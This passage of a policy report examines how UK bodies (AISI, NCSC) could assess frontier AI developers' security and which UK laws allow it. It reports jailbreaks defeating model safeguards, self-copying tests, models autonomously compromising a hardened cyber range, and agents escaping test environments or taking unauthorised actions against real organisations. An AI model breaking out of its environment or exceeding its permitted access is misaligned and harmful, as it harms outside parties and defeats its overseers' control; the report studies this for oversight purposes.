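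Some critics worried that the institute would be too lenient. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the risks of using frontier AI in defence, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would let systems be approved before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. Kyle had given some grounds for this concern by announcing, on the same day, a partnership with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and the economy. A separate government unit handled that partnership, but a government that wants a company's help has a reason to be lenient with it. The same conflict would arise if AISI assessed a developer's security.

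Neither the press release nor Kyle's letter mentions stolen model weights or the security of developers' networks, staff and buildings. The risks they list come from people using a model or from the model itself. "Security" in the new name therefore meant protecting the public and the country from AI, and did not cover protecting AI companies from intruders. The order to test open models fits this reading, because anyone can download an open model's weights without stealing them.

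AISI has moved closer to that second task since then, mainly through its research programme with the NCSC on protecting model weights. Its published research agenda still lists cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. AISI says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. It could be doing unpublished work on developers' networks, but there is no public evidence of this.

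### What AISI measures

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) is the fullest public account of its testing and covers more than 30 frontier systems. The institute's methods range from automatically marked questions to experiments in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help. The results show that the models improved quickly.

| What AISI tested | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
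|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% for the best models |
| Length of cyber task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long an expert would need | Under 10 minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour |
| Software tasks that take a person more than an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Simplified tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers | 5% success in 2023 | 60% |
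| Open-ended biology and chemistry questions | Below PhD-level experts until 2024 | Up to 60% above the experts' score |

These figures probably understate what the models could do. One leading model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by almost ten percentage points when AISI improved the tools and instructions around it. Progress has also sped up. The length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling about every eight months in 2025, and AISI has since found a faster rate.

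Of these, the copying tests are the most relevant to a developer's own security, because a developer would need to know whether a model can copy itself before giving it network access. AISI had seen no model try to copy itself unprompted. But its tests measure only the model's ability, and someone would still have to check whether the developer's barriers would stop a model from copying itself.

AISI also tests safeguards by attacking them. Its researchers pose as malicious users and look for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. By December 2025, they had found one for every system they tested.

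Some safeguards had become much harder to beat. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting answers about biological misuse from one model. Another model, released six months later, took an expert more than seven hours and required inventing a new method. Once found, both methods worked most of the time. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse improved more slowly, and basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent models.

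AISI calls these two systems Model A and Model B, and says the report isn't meant to compare developers. Readers therefore can't tell which developer's safeguards failed within ten minutes. If AISI reported security assessments in the same way, ministers might learn which laboratory had failed, but its customers would not.

### Attacks on practice networks

AISI's cyber ranges, which are practice networks for AI models to attack, bring its work closer to company security. In the 2025 report, models increasingly passed the first of nine stages in one range but seldom passed the second or third. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish one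 of AISI's multi-step simulations.

That simulated company had a small, weakly defended network with a deliberate way in. AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences and no deliberate way in. The American security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC helped to review its security design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

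The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It gave each model the goal of taking control of the research part of the network and provided no human help.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
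| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | | |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but the two Astra models beat it the first time AISI used it.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching it. Some of the usual Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest fixes. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result is therefore better evidence about an attacker who already has some access to the network than about one trying to get in.

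The range was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models fewer ways to break in but also less to search. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, a larger budget or a human partner might have improved them.

In its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC warned that frontier models change the risk calculation for every organisation.

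### What Zero Energy means for a laboratory's defences

Zero Energy is the closest thing to an AI laboratory in AISI's public record, because its fictional owner's most valuable asset is research. Real laboratories have security teams and may not be as easy to compromise, but the result still affects how an assessor should judge them.

RAND's security levels rank attackers by resources and skill, but cheap AI attacks make that ranking less clear. A hundred runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total under $17,000, which a small criminal group could afford, though it would first need a comparable model without safeguards. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that it had tightened Astra's safeguards before launch, and it vets people who want broader access.

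Those restrictions may not hold attackers back for long. In its 2025 report, AISI cited outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is still about that size, attackers could download a model in 2027 that is as capable as the Astra models. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights and remove its safeguards, so one laboratory's poor security could put the others at risk.

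An attack's duration also matters. The imaginary laboratory in the CAF example checked its logs every morning. An attack that began at midnight and matched the fastest Zero Energy run would finish at 5.18 a.m., before anyone looked. A run of median length would still be under way when staff arrived. They might catch it if it left traces they recognised, but a test without a security team can't show how likely that is.

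An assessment would also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed on the range, but the two models that followed it within months succeeded. A laboratory that passed a demanding test in the summer might fail the same test by December without having changed anything. An assessor should therefore record which AI models the testers used, and repeat the test when much stronger ones appear.

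Developers are the first to face these attackers because they run new models on their own computers, sometimes with the safeguards off. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. An assessor could ask the developer to show what its newest model could reach if it tried to attack the laboratory from inside.

AISI could also use such models as testers. Its staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, and AISI says they found and fixed several real problems. This test of its own systems is probably the closest published example of AISI assessing an organisation's security.

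A developer would have good reason to be careful about letting those testers onto its live network. In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 AISI test runs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. AISI had given the agents open internet access. A similar mistake on a developer's network could interrupt a training run or expose the model weights that the test was meant to protect.

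### What developers let AISI see

AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that both companies gave AISI in-depth access to models, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Knowing how a filter decides what to block saves testers time, because they can go straight to its likely weak points instead of finding them by trial and error.

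The collaborations are meant to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help the companies fix weaknesses. The US government's equivalent body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does similar work with both companies and cooperates with AISI. Google DeepMind has its own agreement with AISI, and Microsoft announced a collaboration in May 2026 that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

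"Model security" in the title of AISI's account means how well a model resists attempts to get round its safeguards. The account does not mention staff accounts, office networks or the storage of weights, so a developer could keep every promise described there and still refuse to show AISI its list of administrators.

The companies have still shown AISI a good deal of trust. For Zero Energy, OpenAI let AISI use an unreleased model with its cyber safeguards off. OpenAI rates that model "Critical" for cyber security, its highest risk category. A company willing to give that access might also consider showing AISI how it protects the model.

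The developers benefit from these tests. Skilled testers can find faults before criminals do, and the developers can tell customers that a government has examined the product. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), an opinion article by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, credits AISI's tests before release with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

A network inspection would offer similar benefits, but its findings could be harder for a developer to deal with. A developer can often fix a weak safeguard before it releases the model. If inspectors find an unguarded route to the weights, the developer also has to investigate whether someone has already used it, and may have to tell investors, customers or the American authorities.

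### When access failed

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Its access has failed at least twice, and the causes were different.

Greg Clark, who then chaired the Commons science committee, said developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to submit new models to the institute. But before the general election of July 2024, the committee reported that some developers had not given the institute access before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to name any companies that had refused and to publish their reasons. Publicity was about the strongest pressure available, since the companies had broken no law.

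In 2026 the obstacle to AISI's access was the American government. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior US official explained the request by saying "they're American companies" and called it existing policy for every new frontier model.

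Anthropic seems to have complied with the White House request. It did not give AISI Mythos 5.1, a model it had made available only to a group of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with different models, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. Kelly counts this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had changed its mind and that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. This account comes from a Reuters summary of the story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

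Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports, so the restriction may well have lasted longer. The American official described it as existing policy, which also suggests that it began before the newspapers heard of it.

Access seems to have resumed. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and the company published the model's safety document on 17 November.

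If the US government worries about a British body testing a model before American systems are ready for it, it could object more strongly to British officials mapping the defences of the model's developer. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which might make American agreement harder to get, though the two countries also share a great deal of intelligence. A British assessment of OpenAI or Anthropic would probably need the White House's consent as well as the company's.

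A developer could also refuse access at the worst time. AISI can test a model after its release and still learn most of what it wanted to know about the model's abilities. But if a security assessment starts 17 days late, a thief may already have exploited a serious hole in the developer's network.

### The tester as a target

Access creates risks even when everyone consents to it, because a tester who can reach an unreleased model gives thieves another way to reach it. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research organisation, studied this problem through three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents the results.

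Testers can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can only send questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the developer's documents. Deeper access allows more thorough tests, but it would also give more to an intruder who took over the tester's account.

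The researchers name seven categories of risk. The examples below are invented, but each could happen to a government tester.

| Risk | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Model theft | A spy copies weights that a developer has let a tester examine |
| Capability reconstruction | A thief collects thousands of answers through a tester's account and trains an imitation |
| Model manipulation | An intruder uses a tester's access to alter the model |
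| Jailbreak or safety bypass | A criminal obtains the tester's notes on how to defeat a safeguard |
| Accidental exposure | A tester saves confidential safeguard details in a folder that too many colleagues can open |
| Credential compromise | An attacker steals the password a tester uses to reach an unreleased model |
| Access persistence | A developer forgets to close the tester's account when the work ends |

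Google supported the RUSI study, and as the owner of a frontier developer it has an interest in how much access outsiders receive. The study covers only private companies and independent researchers, not government regulators, so applying it to AISI is an inference. The inference seems safe, because a stolen login works the same way whether it belongs to a civil servant or a contractor.

AISI may be an especially attractive target because it works with several developers. A hostile state that broke into it might find details of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards in one place, along with notes on weaknesses the companies had not yet fixed. If AISI also assessed developers' security, it could hold their network plans and lists of unprotected machines, which would be more useful to a thief than almost anything it learns from testing a model.

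Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar precautions, such as giving testers only the access they need, for a limited time, and collecting as little data as possible. Following these in a security assessment, inspectors could work on the developer's computers and take away only their findings. They could also leave system names and network addresses out of those findings, as British banks do in their reports to regulators.

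Before agreeing to an assessment, a developer could reasonably ask for evidence of AISI's own security. Government departments did badly when independent reviewers checked their systems, and AISI found problems in its own platform. An outside review of AISI, perhaps by one of the NCSC's approved firms, would help provide that evidence. It would also show developers that the institute accepts the kind of check it wants them to undergo.

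### From a model to a company

A developer can arrange most model tests by giving AISI an account and some documents, but it would have to provide much more for an inspection of the company.

| | Testing a model | Inspecting the company |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | An account for the model, sometimes with safeguards off | Accounts on office and research networks, and entry to buildings |
| Information | How the safeguards work | Network plans, access records, logs and the location of every copy of the weights |
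| Permission | The developer's | The developer's, and that of any cloud company or landlord whose systems the testers touch |
| Testers | AI researchers and experts in subjects such as biology | Network testers, chip specialists and people who know how states attack |
| Place | Mostly remote | Partly in offices and data centres, often abroad |
| Main danger | Someone steals the model or the safeguard details | The test interrupts the developer's work, or someone steals a map of its defences |

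Consent to a security assessment would be more complicated than consent to model testing is now. OpenAI can decide alone to let AISI test a model. If the same model runs in another company's data centre, that company controls the building and some of the machines, and it has other customers to protect. Inspectors might have to stop at the boundary between the two companies, where a real attacker might look for mistakes.

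The inspectors would also need some freedom to choose what they examine. When AISI tests a model, the developer tells it which model to use, and AISI can ask that model anything. But a developer under inspection could steer the inspectors away from its weakest systems unless they picked their own examples, as NCSC staff did at Huawei.

Neither agency has all the necessary skills on its own. The NCSC knows more about networks and hostile states, while AISI knows how laboratories use their models and so could judge which researchers need to read the weights. AISI also has working relationships with developers, which would help when inspectors asked for something developers were reluctant to provide.

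Staff time would be a serious limit. AISI's technical staff already have to keep up with several developers' releases, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them. They suggest that AISI could help set requirements for private firms that evaluate AI for government, and that the UK's national accreditation body could then certify those firms. Their proposal is mainly about model evaluation, but the NCSC already uses a similar method for security testing, and it could write a joint standard with AISI for firms that inspect AI laboratories. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that even their proposal would take AISI beyond its present remit and would need a political decision.

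A developer and AISI could try a smaller check without waiting for that decision. The next time a developer gives AISI an account for an unreleased model, AISI could ask who else can access the model, where the copies of its weights are, and when the controls on those copies were last tested. With the developer's agreement, the NCSC could check the answers against live records. This would cover only one model, but the developer would not have to open its whole network, and both sides would learn whether a larger inspection was practical.

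## What existing UK law allows the agencies to do

Ministers set up AISI inside a government department without legislation, so its staff have no special legal right to see a developer's records. The NCSC has a legal basis as part of GCHQ, but for assessing developers' security this amounts to permission to help. Stronger powers belong mostly to ministers and sector regulators, and usually depend on what a company does besides training AI models.

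### Permission to advise

The Intelligence Services Act 1994 gives GCHQ two functions. It gathers intelligence from signals and equipment, and it gives advice and assistance on languages, cryptography and "other matters relating to the protection of information and other material". The second function covers most of the NCSC's work.

In 1994 GCHQ could give assistance with information security only to the government, the armed forces and organisations chosen under a procedure set by the Prime Minister. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 widened the list to anyone GCHQ considers appropriate, "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere". NCSC staff could therefore lawfully spend a month in Anthropic's San Francisco office reviewing how it stores its weights, if Anthropic invited them. "Assistance" is probably broad enough to include a test attack, if the company agreed.

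If Anthropic refused, the NCSC could not use the Act to compel it. The Act also does not require companies to follow the advice they receive.

A developer that invited the NCSC in would want to know who else would learn about its weaknesses. The Act requires GCHQ's director to ensure that the agency discloses information only as far as necessary for its functions or for criminal proceedings. Those functions include advising the government on protecting information, which could well cover briefing ministers on a developer's defences. The developer and the NCSC would therefore need to agree before the work began on who would be told.

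### Testing without permission

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to try to access a program or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or ten if the person also means to impair a computer or is reckless about doing so. Good intentions are no defence, so an AISI researcher who tried a guessed password on a developer's storage server, just to see whether it worked, would commit the basic offence even without opening a file.

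The Act applies if either the person or the computer is in the UK. It would therefore apply to a tester in London who attacked a server in California, and the tester would probably break American law as well.

Only someone entitled to control access to a computer can authorise others to access it, so testers who might reach a cloud company's systems would need that company's permission as well as the developer's.

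AI agents make this harder because the offence depends on what a person intended and knew, and an agent might move from the agreed network into someone else's, as agents did in AISI's own tests in July. Operators who did not expect this might have committed no crime, but they would find that harder to argue if it happened again. A contract for such a test should therefore specify technical limits on where the agents can go, as well as a list of permitted addresses.

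GCHQ can lawfully break into computers without the owner's consent if it has a warrant. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, a minister must find the intrusion proportionate and necessary for national security or one of a few other purposes. A senior judge reviews the decision before the warrant is issued, or afterwards in urgent cases. Both must consider whether GCHQ could reasonably get the same result by other means.

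That requirement alone probably rules out warrants for routine assessments, since GCHQ could ask the developer first. The 1994 Act also provides for warrants to interfere with property, but GCHQ can get one only to support its intelligence function, not its advisory one. A warrant would be more plausible in an emergency, for example if GCHQ wanted to watch a hostile state that it believed was already moving through a developer's network.

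Covert access would also be a poor way to assess a company's security. The assessors could not interview the storage administrators or ask for the list of people who can read the weights. They could not tell the company what to repair without revealing that they had accessed its systems. If the company were American, discovery would probably end AISI's voluntary access to its models.

### Conditions on deals

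The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine a change of control over a company or an asset, and block it or impose conditions if it threatens national security. AI is one of the sensitive areas in which a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company's shares or votes. The original definition covered AI for identifying people and objects, for advanced robotics and for cyber security. A frontier developer would probably fall within it, because its models are used for many kinds of cyber security work.

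Ministers can also call in deals that the parties did not have to report to the government, including some involving foreign companies that operate or sell in the UK. They can demand information from the parties and others, and can impose strict conditions on a deal. In 2022, for example, they let the investment firm Epiris buy Sepura, which makes radios for the emergency services, on terms that included stronger protection of sensitive technology and government rights to audit its information and premises.

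Terms like those on an AI developer would amount to a compulsory security assessment, and the NCSC could advise on the technical requirements. This is probably the strongest power in existing law for assessing developers, but ministers can use it only when there is a deal. A company can train a dangerous model, store its weights insecurely and hire whomever it likes without triggering the Act. Ministers cannot call in Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because the power covers only deals from November 2020 onwards.

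The Act also covers some assets, including information with commercial value, so ministers could in principle examine a sale or licence of model weights and attach security conditions to the copy sold or licensed. It would be harder for the same order to cover the developer's other copies, unless the risk from the deal extended to those copies too.

### Regulators with power to inspect

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations) contain the powers a security assessor would want. They apply to operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital service providers, as a minister told Parliament in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief. The digital services covered are online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing.

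These organisations must take appropriate and proportionate measures to secure the systems their services rely on. Each sector has a regulator, which can demand documents, enter business premises, take statements, and either test systems itself or order the company to test them. The regulator may carry out an inspection itself, appoint someone else to do it, or require the company to hire an approved inspector. It can then order the company to correct failings, and can fine it up to £17 million for the most serious breaches.

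The NCSC is not one of these regulators. It receives incident reports and gives technical support, and regulators use its Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF). A regulator could probably bring in NCSC staff or one of its approved firms for an inspection, but the regulator would still hold the legal power to inspect.

Training a frontier model is not on the list of covered services. A developer that also runs a large cloud business may already have duties for that business, and an inspector could examine any systems the cloud business shares with the research side. A separate research cluster holding an unreleased model would probably not be covered, because no British cloud customer relies on it.

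It is less clear whether selling access to a model over the internet is itself "cloud computing". In UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of digital services, partly to find out whether the definition already includes large language models. Because this is unclear, a developer's lawyers could reasonably argue that the definition does not cover them.

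### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government wants to update these regulations through the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025), which concerns systems that people use or rely on for "the carrying on of essential activities". The Bill is mainly about keeping services running, so it would apply to a frontier developer only if the developer provides such a service or supplies somebody who does.

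The Bill entered the Commons on 12 November 2025 and passed there on 16 June 2026. The Lords held its second reading in July and began detailed scrutiny in September, according to the stages listed in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). As of 6 December, the Bill is close to becoming law but is not yet binding.

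The Bill treats large data centres as essential services. As introduced, it covered those with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for its own use. IT load is the power available to the computers, leaving out cooling and other equipment.

The definition includes the building and its supply of power, cooling and security, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. An operator that rents out space would have to protect these things. It usually cannot log in to its tenants' computers, and an inspector examining its service would have little reason to do so. The inspector might confirm that the doors and cooling controls are secure without learning who can read a tenant's model weights.

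**Managed IT providers.** The Bill also covers large and medium-sized companies that manage other organisations' IT systems. Giving customers a chatbot would not normally count as managing their systems. A developer might be covered if its AI agents administered a British company's network under contract, though this part of the Bill was probably written for conventional IT contractors.

**Critical suppliers.** A regulator could designate a company as a critical supplier if problems there might disrupt an essential service badly enough to affect the economy or daily life. This is the Bill's most flexible category. A developer could qualify if, for example, several power companies depended on its model to balance the grid. The case for designation would be much weaker if office staff only used the model to draft emails.

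A few invented arrangements show how much depends on who runs what.

| Arrangement | Whom the Bill would probably regulate |
|---|---|
| A developer rents part of another company's 40-megawatt data centre in Britain | The data centre operator |
| A developer runs a 12-megawatt British centre solely for its own use | The developer, as operator of the centre |
| A developer runs a 6-megawatt British research cluster solely for its own use | Nobody, because the cluster is below 10 megawatts |
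| A developer trains a model in California and sells access to British offices | Nobody, unless the service counts as cloud computing |
| A regulator decides that British hospitals depend on that model | The developer, as a critical supplier |

The 6-megawatt cluster matters because a very small part of it could hold the weights. Electricity use is a sensible way to estimate how many customers a power cut would affect, but it poorly indicates what a thief could take. Kidron proposed letting Ofcom regulate smaller data centres if an incident could significantly affect the economy or society. That test would still not clearly cover a theft that didn't interrupt any customer's service.

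Travers Smith explains that the Bill applies to companies that provide the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established, so a developer would not be exempt merely because it is foreign. Collecting evidence or entering a building abroad would still require cooperation from the company or the local authorities.

### Reports within 24 hours

A regulated company would have to send an initial report within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident, and a fuller one within 72 hours. The reports would go to both the regulator and the NCSC, according to Business Quarter. Data centre operators, managed IT providers and digital service providers would also have to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed and tell them.

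The Bill would help with stolen weights by extending reporting requirements to significant incidents that compromise a system's security without immediately interrupting the service. If a developer in scope found that a spy had copied weights from the system serving its British customers, it could no longer decline to report the theft just because the service kept running. It might still argue that the theft had no significant effect on the service or its users.

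The NCSC would then have a legal right to receive information about a developer's security for the first time, but only after a failure. The 24 hours also start only when the company becomes aware of the incident. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks pointed out in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal took months to be detected and disclosed. She argued that companies should have to monitor their agents as they run, as well as report incidents.

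The Bill as introduced would raise the highest ordinary fine to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Regulators would keep their powers to inspect, test and order repairs, and could use them on the newly covered companies.

### Directions on national security grounds

If a compromised system creates a risk to national security, the Bill would also let a minister direct the company responsible to take particular steps, even if the company has not broken the rules. The steps would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could include hiring a "skilled person", meaning someone with expertise in securing networks.

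Baroness Lloyd, the cyber minister, proposed widening this power in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), dated 4 September. The original clause covered only companies the Bill already regulated. The amendments would let ministers make regulations naming other companies that carry on an essential activity in the UK or provide "essential goods or services". Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations, but in urgent cases ministers could act first and seek approval within 28 days.

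This power could apply directly to a frontier developer if ministers decided that its model was an essential service. A minister might then order the developer to isolate the machines that hold the weights, for example, and could send inspectors to check that it had done so. Ministers probably could not use the power for regular assessments of every developer, because they would need a risk arising from a particular company's systems, and they might not know about that risk without an assessment.

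A second group of amendments would let ministers give directions about a vendor's products, much as the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 let them restrict Huawei's. A minister could tell a hospital or power company to stop using a developer's model, even if the developer was abroad. The customer would have to comply. The developer would lose sales, but the direction would not require it to give inspectors access to its network or fix anything.

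Under these vendor provisions, a company would need a minister's approval before appointing a skilled person, and the minister could rely on a list of suitable people that GCHQ had published. The NCSC already approves testing firms, so it would have a good starting point for such a list. Ministers could also forbid a company to reveal that it had received a direction if they thought this necessary for national security. That could leave customers and shareholders unaware of a serious weakness.

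### The changes proposed for AI

On 12 October the government said it would explore strengthening the Bill and the wider rules against AI risks. The Cabinet Office singled out loss of control, in which an AI system evades human oversight, and promised to examine how companies could identify and report near misses. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the government wanted serious AI incidents to be "properly reviewed", according to Muncaster.

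The stated aim was to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Protecting a developer's secrets is a different aim, but the work would overlap. For example, reviewers investigating how an agent escaped from a test environment would have to examine the developer's network, and might well find an unprotected route to the model weights.

The government tabled an AI amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that consultation and secondary legislation will follow. Secondary legislation is detailed law that ministers make under an Act, so the most important questions, such as which companies the amendment covers, may stay open for some time after the Bill passes.

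Smith (2026) describes what seems to be the same amendment much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. According to Smith, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make developers test their models and punish those that refused. Smith argues that a developer could become a critical supplier simply because a British energy company or data centre used its model, or one built on its published weights.

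Smith was writing to oppose the clause, and the reading about energy companies may be too broad. Whether a supplier is critical ordinarily depends on how much disruption its failure could cause, so a developer would not qualify merely because a company uses its model. But the two accounts are compatible, because a government that wants to understand incidents needs to get evidence from the companies involved. If Smith is right about inspection, the clause would bring British law closer than it has ever been to compulsory assessment of frontier developers.

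Even then, the power might not cover all of a developer's security, because an inspection triggered by an AI incident might not extend to ordinary spying. The regulations would also have to specify who inspects. AISI and the NCSC are the obvious candidates for the technical work, but a regulator could hold the legal power and ask them for advice.

Britain might also share information from inspections with other countries. Telecompaper reports that the government also proposed limiting international sharing under the Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that includes the United States. American authorities could therefore still receive British findings about an American developer. This might make them more willing to allow an inspection, though it might make the developer less keen on one.

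Members of both Houses wanted to go further. Clement-Jones made the most direct attempt to turn AISI into a regulator, tabling a new clause headed "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". Kidron and others proposed that certain AI products should need AISI's approval before anyone could offer them in the UK. Their list of forbidden abilities includes an AI product copying itself and attacking critical infrastructure, so approval would depend on evaluating the model, and a developer with poor network security could still get it.

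In the Commons, Alex Sobel proposed a "kill switch" that would let the government shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI system threatened a catastrophe, Computer Weekly reported. The switch could stop a stolen model only if the thief ran it in Britain.

Peers debated the September proposals in Grand Committee, where the Lords do not vote and a single objection can block a change. Members often propose amendments there to make a minister explain the government's position, so a proposal shows only that someone raised the idea. The government's own amendments have a much better chance of passing, because it controls the Commons and has said it will pass the Bill. Most recently, on 30 November, it promised an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should cover government services, according to the Prime Minister's Office. At present, many of those services would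 be exempt from the legal duties the Bill places on companies.

### Powers outside the Bill

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content. Extending this power to cover the storage of model weights would invite a challenge in court. By October, the government had neither used the power nor introduced its promised law on the most powerful models, according to Rough's *AI safety* (2026). In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British regulation.

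The table compares the laws by four things an assessor might need to do. The last two rows describe proposals that are not yet in force.

| Law, and who holds the power | Demand information | Enter premises | Order a test | Order a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Services Act 1994: GCHQ, when advising | No | No | No | No |
| Computer Misuse Act 1990: nobody | No; access needs consent or another legal authority | No | No | No |
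| National Security and Investment Act 2021: ministers | Yes, in connection with a deal | Only through a condition on a deal | Only through a condition on a deal | Only through a condition on a deal |
| NIS Regulations 2018: sector regulators | Yes, from covered services | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill: sector regulators | Yes, from a wider group that includes large data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes |
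| The same Bill: ministers, by national security direction | Yes | Yes, to check that a company has obeyed | Probably, as a step the direction requires | Yes |

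## What a UK assessment could reach at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's London base ought to make it the easiest frontier developer for a British body to assess, but its models' weights are probably in Google data centres elsewhere. The company began in London, and Google bought it in 2014. Fortune (2025) reported in December that its headquarters were still in London, and many of the people who could access the weights work there.

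### The British company and its American owner

The British company is DeepMind Technologies Limited. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, it does AI research and development for other companies in the group, which paid it £1,325 million that year. Its intermediate parent, the American company Google LLC, has promised it financial support. Alphabet owns both companies.

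Other Alphabet companies employ everyone who works for the British company. One of them may be Google UK Limited, since it also provides research services to the group. An assessor who wanted to see background checks on London staff would first have to find out which company held them.

The assessor would also need permission from someone with the authority to give it. The 2024 accounts list two directors, one of whom gave Companies House an address in Dublin. The directors could probably let an assessor into the London offices, but it is doubtful that they could authorise an attack on Google's network.

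The British company's energy use suggests it has no training cluster. The company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating in 2024, an average of about 845 kilowatts. Large offices could plausibly use that much, but a cluster that trains frontier models needs tens of megawatts or more. The figure covers only operations that DeepMind Technologies controls, so another Google company could be running AI computers in Britain.

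Google doesn't seem to have published a list of the sites where it trains and serves its models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) identifies the training hardware as TPUs, AI chips that Google designs.

Control of the models has moved away from London. In August 2026 Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of Google DeepMind, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, became chair. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, links the change to delayed models and a string of departures. The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View, California, within the previous year, and that oversight of Gemini, Google's main family of models, moved there too. The person who could order better protection for Gemini's weights therefore probably works in California.

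### What Google promises about security

Google's main public commitments are in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026. It defines "Critical Capability Levels", which are thresholds at which a model without added protections could contribute to severe harm. For each threshold it recommends a minimum security level, using RAND's scale as a guide.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
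|---|---|---|
| Help attackers with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The attackers who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
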